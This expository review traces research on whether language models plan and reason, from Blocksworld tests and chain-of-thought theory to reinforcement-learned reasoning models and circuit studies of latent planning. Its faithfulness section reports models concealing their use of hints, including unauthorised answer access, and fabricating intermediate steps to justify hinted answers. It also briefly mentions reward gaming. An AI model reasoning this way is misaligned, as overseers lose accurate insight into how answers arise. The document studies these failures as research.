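A score of 34% could mean that GPT-4 planned badly, or that it did not plan and sometimes produced a familiar sequence that happened to work. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers changed the names but kept the rules. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". The eight-step plan above would begin "feast object a from object b, succumb object a". The prompt states every rule in the new vocabulary, so the problem is still solvable. A second version uses random strings of letters and digits as names.

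Long before disguised problems were used to test language models, the planning researcher Drew McDermott put some into the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of particular subjects.

With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 fell from 206 correct plans out of 600 on plain Blocksworld to 26 with the misleading words and 12 with the random strings. Without an example, it fell from 210 to one and zero. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes on plain Blocksworld probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change".

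Other results supported the same conclusion. When the researchers took problems that InstructGPT-3 had solved and replaced the example in the prompt with a different one, its accuracy fell sharply, although the rules and the problem were the same. GPT-4 was also not reliably better at problems with shorter solutions, which usually take less work for a program that searches for a plan. The performance of a system that recalls something similar depends more on how familiar the problem looks.

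The human baseline covered only plain Blocksworld, and people might also struggle with "feast" and "succumb", but they could write down what each word stands for and then solve the problem as usual. The researchers later gave GPT-4 this help, in the form of a key that translated every term back into blocks and suggested working in those terms. Its score rose only to 10%. GPT-4 could translate text well and solve about a third of the plain problems, but it could rarely do both in sequence.

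The renaming tests show that GPT-4's success depended on familiar words, so it failed by the definition of reasoning given earlier. They are weaker evidence that it was retrieving plans, because the problems were randomly generated and GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen many of them before. It may have adapted fragments of similar text, or it may have done some real working out but needed words like "stack" and "table" to use what it knew about objects. Either would explain why its performance collapsed when the words were changed.

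### The thesis that language models can't plan

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) generalised from these results in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argue that language models cannot plan or check their own plans without outside help, and that people who think otherwise often confuse knowledge about planning with planning. A model may know what a wedding needs and what usually comes first, but in a working plan, no step can spoil another. In many demonstrations, either the steps hardly affected each other or a person kept correcting the model until the plan worked.

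Kambhampati and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument. A language model takes about the same time to produce each token, however hard the question is, but some yes-or-no questions in logic can take arbitrarily long to settle. A model that answers such a question with a single token therefore can't be working it out. This is a good argument about immediate answers, but a model that writes intermediate steps can use more tokens on harder problems. They anticipated this reply and said that prompting or training a model to write out steps changes the original task. They could also say, at the time, that doing so barely helped with planning. The reasoning models that appeared later that year made the reply much stronger.

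Their evidence on self-checking came from graph colouring, the task of colouring a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. A computer can easily check a colouring, but finding one can be very hard. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at finding them. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues take this as a further sign of retrieval, since checking would be no easier than finding for a system that retrieves its answers.

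The paper also warned that people rushing to build agents were confusing acting with planning. A model that can call a tool can act, but a series of such actions will not necessarily reach a goal.

### LLM-Modulo

The second half of the paper's title is a proposal. Language models know a little about almost everything and are good at suggesting ideas, so Kambhampati and colleagues would let them suggest plans and leave the checking to software that can be trusted. They call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

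1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. "Hard" critics such as VAL check correctness, while "soft" critics judge matters like style and may themselves be language models.
3. If any hard critic objects, a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. When all the hard critics approve, the system returns the plan.

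Any plan the system returns is correct if the critics have the right rules. But the system may never return a plan, because it depends on the model proposing a good one.

Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried a simple version with GPT-4 and the plan checker VAL. They took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 solved 41 of them (82%), in fewer than four rounds on average. If those 50 were typical, GPT-4 with a checker would solve about 88% of the full set, more than people did, though the people had no checker. GPT-4 also solved 35 of 50 Logistics problems it had failed, but only five on Mystery Blocksworld. The Mystery result fits the view that good ideas have to come from the model, since the checker can only reject bad ones.

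GPT-4's faulty plans were useful as drafts too. A classical planner called LPG can start from a flawed plan and repair it. On Blocksworld, it needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from nothing and 20.1 from a random plan. With the Mystery names, GPT-4's drafts gave no advantage over starting from nothing.

A classical planner alone would solve all these problems faster. The case for LLM-Modulo is stronger for tasks that no one has fully written out in formal notation, such as planning a holiday with a budget and vague preferences. Kambhampati and colleagues see the same approach in Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaGeometry, which pair a language model with a program that checks its mathematical ideas. The success of such systems is better evidence about the whole system than about the language model alone, as it is when a model passes its problem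 to a classical planner.

### The test of o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) had tested it on the same 600 problems for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRM means "large reasoning model"). The table gives the number of problems solved without an example in the prompt. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the best earlier score on plain Blocksworld, and Fast Downward is a classical planner.

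| System | Plain Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 (97.8%) | 317 (52.8%) | 224 (37.3%) |
| Fast Downward | 600 (100%) | 600 (100%) | 600 (100%) |

People who thought language models were learning to reason could point to the last column. Earlier models had solved none or almost none of the renamed problems, and o1-preview solved more than a third. Kambhampati's group had designed these problems so that retrieval would not be enough, and they made new random names for this test in case o1-preview had seen the old ones in training. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a follow-up by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), found a similar pattern in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of those with random names. The researchers wrote that earlier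 models were roughly "approximate retrievers", whereas o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner".

Sceptics could point to the same row of the table, which shows that renaming lowered o1-preview's score by 60 percentage points even though it doesn't change the logic of the problems. The model also solved only 23.6% of 110 larger plain problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps. If o1-preview had the same small chance of error at every step, its 97.8% on the short problems would imply a score of at least 64% even on plans of 40 steps. So each step must also have been harder for it in the larger problems. Part of the fall may have had other causes, since the researchers presented the larger problems in formal notation instead of English, and this early version of o1 appeared to have a limit on how long it could reason.

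The model also did poorly on impossible problems. The researchers changed 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model correctly identified 27 as impossible, gave a full but wrong plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the rest. It sometimes gave odd arguments for wrong answers, and in one case it counted a goal as achieved because it had been true partway through the plan.

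Fast Downward was also faster, cheaper and more reliable than o1-preview. The planner took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, at almost no cost, and its answers are guaranteed to be correct. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on plain problems and 111 seconds on those with random names, and cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. This was a good reason not to use o1-preview for stacking blocks. It has less bearing on whether o1-preview could plan, since a system can plan slowly and unreliably, and Fast Downward can't read a request in English.

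The two camps could also disagree about what kind of system had improved. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati put o1 in a new class and kept "LLMs still can't plan" in their title. They had some reason to, because OpenAI had disclosed little about how o1 worked and had presented it as the start of a new series. But o1 was still a neural network trained on text, and people used it through ChatGPT. Those users now had a system that could sometimes plan when the names in a problem were unfamiliar, which earlier models could hardly ever do.

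## 2024 to 2025: training models to reason before answering

o1-preview differed most visibly from GPT-4 in writing a long chain of thought before each answer. Researchers had known since 2022 that writing out steps helps language models with arithmetic and logic, although it had barely helped GPT-4 with planning. OpenAI's new approach was to use reinforcement learning to train a model to make better use of its chain of thought.

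### Writing out the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave a model school maths problems. In one, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. The prompt began with a solved problem about tennis balls. The model answered 27 when that solution gave only the final number. When the solution also showed the working, the model wrote out its own (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and answered correctly.

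Eight worked examples of this kind more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, without changing the models' parameters. The method only helped models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the content of the steps. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, to see whether extra tokens were enough. In another, it gave the answer before the steps, to see whether the worked examples merely helped it recall relevant knowledge. Both methods did about as well as asking for the answer alone. The researchers also read 50 solutions in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer, and found that the working was valid in 48. The answers therefore depended on the earlier steps,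 as the definition of reasoning requires, though this does not show that every step mattered.

### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. It can do many operations in parallel within a layer, but only a limited number one after another. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model that writes down an intermediate result can continue from there.

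Suppose five different cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps: first and fourth, second and fifth, and so on. A person can find the final order by writing down the new order after each swap. Every step is trivial, and there are only 120 possible orders. A transformer that has to answer immediately must instead combine the whole list within its fixed number of layers. (With four cups or fewer there are parallel shortcuts, so five is the smallest hard case.)

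*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve, which excludes long lists of swaps |
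| About log *n* | slightly more at best |
| About *n* | anything a finite-state machine can, including the swaps |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | exactly the yes-or-no problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed set of states that changes state after each symbol it reads. The order of the cups is such a state. "Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The claim that immediate answers can't handle the swaps rests on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists believe. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result from 2024, which found that written steps let a transformer with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems grew.

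So for problems like the swaps, written steps get around the fixed time per token on which Kambhampati and colleagues had based their theoretical argument. The theorem may also explain why the dots failed, since a dot gives the model another pass but carries no intermediate result. (Those models had no training in using dots, which may be explanation enough.)

The theorem shows what some transformer could do with ideal parameters and a slightly idealised design, but not that training will find those parameters. It also doesn't cover all of planning, because classical planning in general probably can't be solved in polynomial time. Finding a valid Blocksworld plan can easily be done in polynomial time if the plan need not be the shortest. So when GPT-4 was allowed to write out steps and still failed, the cause was how it used those steps rather than a lack of computing power.

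### Rewarding correct answers

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, described a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. The main evidence came from the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 1.8 questions on average, and o1 solved 11.1, with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, programming and data analysis, but not for some natural language tasks.

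OpenAI did not publish the algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which later appeared in Nature. DeepSeek created R1-Zero by taking a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained and training it by reinforcement learning, without first showing it any human-written solutions. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Simple software then checked the final answers, or ran the code for programming questions, and checked the use of the tags.

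The algorithm judges each attempt against the others at the same question. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable, but limits how far a single update can go. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly.

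If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a blind spot, because the model would learn the most from questions it can't yet solve.

On the 2024 AIME, R1-Zero's accuracy with one attempt per question rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors. On the hardest level of another maths benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. The training took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek estimates cost about $202,000.

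R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work in writing. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version interrupted its solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. The training did not directly reward self-checking, so DeepSeek presents it as something the model developed by itself.

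This evidence should be discounted a little, because the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical reasoning and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and the model could have learned the habit from either. "Wait" became very common only after step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200. More importantly, a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which suppressing such words shortened the output without lowering accuracy. The paper's own rules for inserting "wait" into an untrained model's output did not reproduce what reinforcement learning achieves. The large rise in accuracy is better evidence of improved reasoning than the change in vocabulary.

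R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and further training on about 800,000 sample answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as o1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning sparingly for tasks such as writing, where another model has to judge the answers, because the trained model may learn to score well without doing the task better. A year after o1-preview, Interconnects wrote that critics of the first reasoning models had been plainly wrong to predict that the gains would not extend beyond the kinds of problem the models were trained on.

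### New ability, or old ability made reliable

The algorithm can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. The pretrained model (the "base model") may therefore already be able to solve the problems, and reinforcement learning may only make it do so more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

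The number of attempts allowed per problem can change which model looks better. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

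Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better when *k* was small, but base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, success at a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success over 256 attempts fell. Base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

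A model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so the researchers read the written reasoning for the hardest problems the base models solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution must pass a full set of software tests.

Yue and colleagues traced the reasoning ability of these models to pretraining. If the base model could already produce the correct chains of thought, then pretraining on text had produced a system that could sometimes reason through competition problems. That would count against the view that language models are only parrots, and also against the conclusion some people draw from these findings, that reasoning models don't really reason.

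An ability that appears once in 256 attempts is also little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. It is even less useful in a long task, where each step has to succeed before the next can start. So becoming "only more reliable" can still make a model useful where it wasn't before.

The most direct challenge came from longer training. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that after more than 2,000 training steps on varied problems, a small model could solve some that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. The clearest cases were logic puzzles rather than standard maths.

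Other researchers built tasks that let them control what counted as new. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that learned to write simulations of bouncing objects. Before reinforcement learning, it almost never solved problems that combined features it had practised only separately, such as a box that both rotates and moves. Afterwards it solved 60–70% of them, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than in training and to find solutions with unseen structures. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning builds a new complex skill only if the base model already has the component skills.

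These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues if "new" means a new combination. Much of human mathematics is new in this sense too.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 reasoning models with the models they were trained from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the earlier model got wrong in all eight attempts. Solving these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four maths and physics sets. Of the 144 physics problems that only the further-trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the working. When a later version of the ProRL model was tested on a physics set with the token limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing in time.

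Yang's comparison is limited, however, because the starting models could already reason at length. They had learned to do so mostly from the output of stronger reasoning models, a method called distillation, which Yue and colleagues had found does add new abilities. Yang therefore measured what one more round of reinforcement learning adds, rather than what separates a reasoning model from a raw text predictor. Yang also didn't test logic puzzles, where the Nvidia group had its best evidence.

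Zhang and colleagues examined where in an answer the gain from training arises. They ran a base model with four billion parameters alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's choice, and otherwise they let the base model write. This replaced only about 4% of tokens, yet accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps but often chose a wrong one. The replacements also nearly doubled the average length of the answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

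In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied when training picks up a rare success. They trained very small models on a puzzle world where the researchers knew the right action exactly. Each run learned a rare action everywhere or not at all. A run had an even chance of learning the action when about 35 groups of attempts could be expected to include a success with it.

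The threshold of 35 shifts with the training setup and probably doesn't carry over to large models, but the arithmetic suggests why longer training might matter. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of including a success, so it would take around 2,200 groups to get 35 that include a success. A long run on similar problems might therefore pick up a solution that a short run would miss.

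Larger models also depend on rare successes to learn. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. The model learned all ten types of problem that it had already solved more than 10% of the time, but only six of the 32 types that it had solved less than 0.5% of the time.

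Outside help can get a model past this barrier. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model always or nearly always failed in 256 attempts, showed it solutions to a small number of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, success over 256 attempts averaged 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points.

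On this evidence, reinforcement learning in small open models mostly makes existing abilities reliable, sometimes combines them in new ways, and rarely adds anything else without help. It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models, because their developers use far more reinforcement learning, on more kinds of task, and outsiders can't run the base models for comparison.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

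OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. OpenAI said in its announcement that the hidden text could let it "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

There is no guarantee that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. R1-Zero's training reward depended on the answer and the tags, so a model that reached the right answer for one reason and wrote down another would have received the same reward. A lot of computation also happens inside the network between one token and the next, and none of it has to appear in the text. Even the words that do appear can have effects that are hard to see from their meaning. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that nearly always began with "Alright". When they made the base model start with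 that word and gave it no other help, it achieved 35% of the full gain from reinforcement learning. The word contains no mathematics, so presumably it steers the model towards a more careful style of solution, but a reader would not guess its importance from the text.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a note that seemed to give unauthorised access to it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

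Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the chain of thought typically argued for the hinted answer as if the model had reached it by working through the question. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hint out for brevity. More reinforcement learning on correct answers made the chains of thought more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off while it was still low.

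The percentages depend heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that faithfulness changes with where and how a cue reaches the model. A model can follow a simple hint such as "the professor says A" without writing anything down, but in August 2025 the evaluation group METR tested hints that required a complicated calculation to use, and found that models almost always wrote the calculation out. Other critics say that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. Still, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, doubt that written reasoning faithfully reflects the model's underlying computation. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) investigates reasoning text that may have no effect on the answer.

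Unfaithful text is strong evidence against the common argument that a model must be reasoning because it writes out its reasoning. A student who copies a neighbour's answer can still write a convincing derivation for it. When a model follows a hint and then defends the answer, the steps it wrote did not produce that answer, and the model did not reason about that question in the way it appeared to.

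An unfaithful chain of thought doesn't show that a model can't reason, just as a student who copies an answer may still be able to solve the problem. Reasoning steps may also happen inside the network without appearing in the text. A better test is to change the problem or the steps, as Wei and colleagues did when they moved the steps after the answer.

The theory suggests that written steps should be hardest to fake on tasks that need more sequential work than the model's layers can do, such as following a long list of swaps. To get such a task right reliably, a model has to pass intermediate results through its text, though people may not be able to follow them. When DeepSeek added its reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became easier to read and the scores fell slightly.

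## 2025 to 2026: looking for plans inside the network

Reasoning that never appears in the text is harder to study, because researchers have to find it among the billions of calculations behind each word. The best-known attempt, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular words. Anthropic had released Haiku, a small commercial model, five months earlier.

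Individual artificial neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyming sound. The researchers then drew a circuit, a diagram of which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to a given output. The circuit describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they steered the original model by turning features up or down as it ran, and checked whether the output changed as the circuit predicted.

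### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Their introductory example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The circuit contained both steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They also replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the sentence and identified the features that represented California. When they ran the original sentence with the California features in place of the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

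The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, as the definition of reasoning requires, although the model did not write that step down. The circuit also had direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route. At least for this sentence, the model both retrieved the answer and reasoned its way to it.

The steps a model takes without writing them out can differ from the ones people learn at school. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the one.

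### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Latent planning is a stronger claim than two-step reasoning because it requires a model's representation of a later output to shape what comes before it. Several earlier studies had trained probes that could predict later words from a model's activations, and some researchers called this planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains that such predictions aren't enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of the coming numbers, even though the model needs no plan to continue the series.

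Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. For example, when a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway, so it did not work back from "Austin" to choose the words before it.

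In 2025, Nainani and colleagues had proposed a test with two similar criteria: a feature must point to a later token, and suppressing the feature early must remove that token and change the words leading up to it.

Planning can also mean comparing several possible futures, which is harder still to establish. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes between containing information about a possible future, working that future out, and using it to make a choice. Using simple symbolic worlds, Sion looked for traces of the routes a model did not choose, and found that a probe could identify the unchosen route from the chosen one by elimination. In a later version that controlled for this, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model ignored the other routes, since the probe may have missed them.

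### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues' poetry experiment meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

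In the circuit, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, which marks the line break. The model had not yet written any of the second line.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead, without the words "like a starving". This fits the circuit, in which the "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", several words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", the model could end the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. The same intervention did not affect the last word when they tried it at each of the other tokens.

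They also added "green" or "rabbit" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, after "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", it wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

The strongest evidence of planning is the change in the earlier words. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end might have swapped "rabbit" for "habit", but that would not explain why it also dropped "like". The 70% figure shows that the model can usually write towards a word that researchers impose, but not how often it picks a word in advance by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model did not always plan.

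The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are selected successes. Even in those examples, the circuits capture only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic says that understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can plan a rhyme, but not that it generally plans what it writes.

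The same paper also describes a case in which Claude, given a hard maths problem and a hint at the answer, worked backwards from the hinted answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Researchers had also detected this kind of unfaithful reasoning from the outside, by checking whether models mention hints they have used.

### The same rhyme without a plan

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. It answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both criteria at any point in the line, so the model apparently improvised the rhyme. Features for the sound of "grab it" and features for compulsion, such as "had to" and "must", combined to produce "habit" only at the last word.

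The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. The researchers took 60 short Python tasks that it could solve and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They could not classify the other 36. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item. The correct program contains a comma and, eight tokens later, the number 1, which refers to the second item because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and left out the sorting rule.

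They also tested a version of the model with pretraining but no post-training. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, the model had features for both the right token and a wrong one, and followed the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model gave the correct formula. They conclude that post-training improves plans rather than creating the ability to make them. The sample is small, but the results are some evidence that training on next-token prediction alone can produce planning over short distances.

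### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size, using five Qwen-3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun.

The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between improved steadily with size. Features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of their mistakes. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

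The "accountant" features might push the output towards "an" directly, without the model working back from the planned word. To check, the researchers changed these features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the others could change too, so most of it must normally pass through other features, such as ones for saying "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the upcoming number 1 requires "is". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

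The results for rhyming couplets were weaker. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but its circuits usually showed little planning for most of the second line. Near the end, features that detect the end of a line of poetry caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. When the researchers steered the larger models towards a different sound, the rhyme often changed, which is forward planning. But the earlier words in the new line made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning, except in features for short phrases such as "in the night".

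Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might be slow to develop. In pretraining, the model always sees the correct earlier words, even when it would have predicted the wrong ones. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may put more pressure on it to plan, because it has to continue from its own mistakes.

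### Where models keep the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer from one rhyme to another, they averaged a model's activations over many first lines with each rhyme and took the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme).

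They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second. In one case, Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues hid the first line, removed the last word of the second and asked the model to fill it in. If "And stood for years, enduring every" tends to bring back "trick" or one of its rhymes, the earlier words must have been leading to that rhyme. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. A similar experiment with questions also worked in all 23 models. Steering the answer from "eye" towards "heart", for example, made "an" less common and "a" more common. They conclude that implicit planning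 is universal in these models, though stronger in larger ones and after post-training.

This result could be consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen-3 models do little backward planning in couplets, because the two tests set different standards. Maar and colleagues looked for any effect above chance and hid the first line, so only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible and kept steering the model, so it could find the new rhyme without help from the words in between. A weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme could easily appear in the first test and not in the second.

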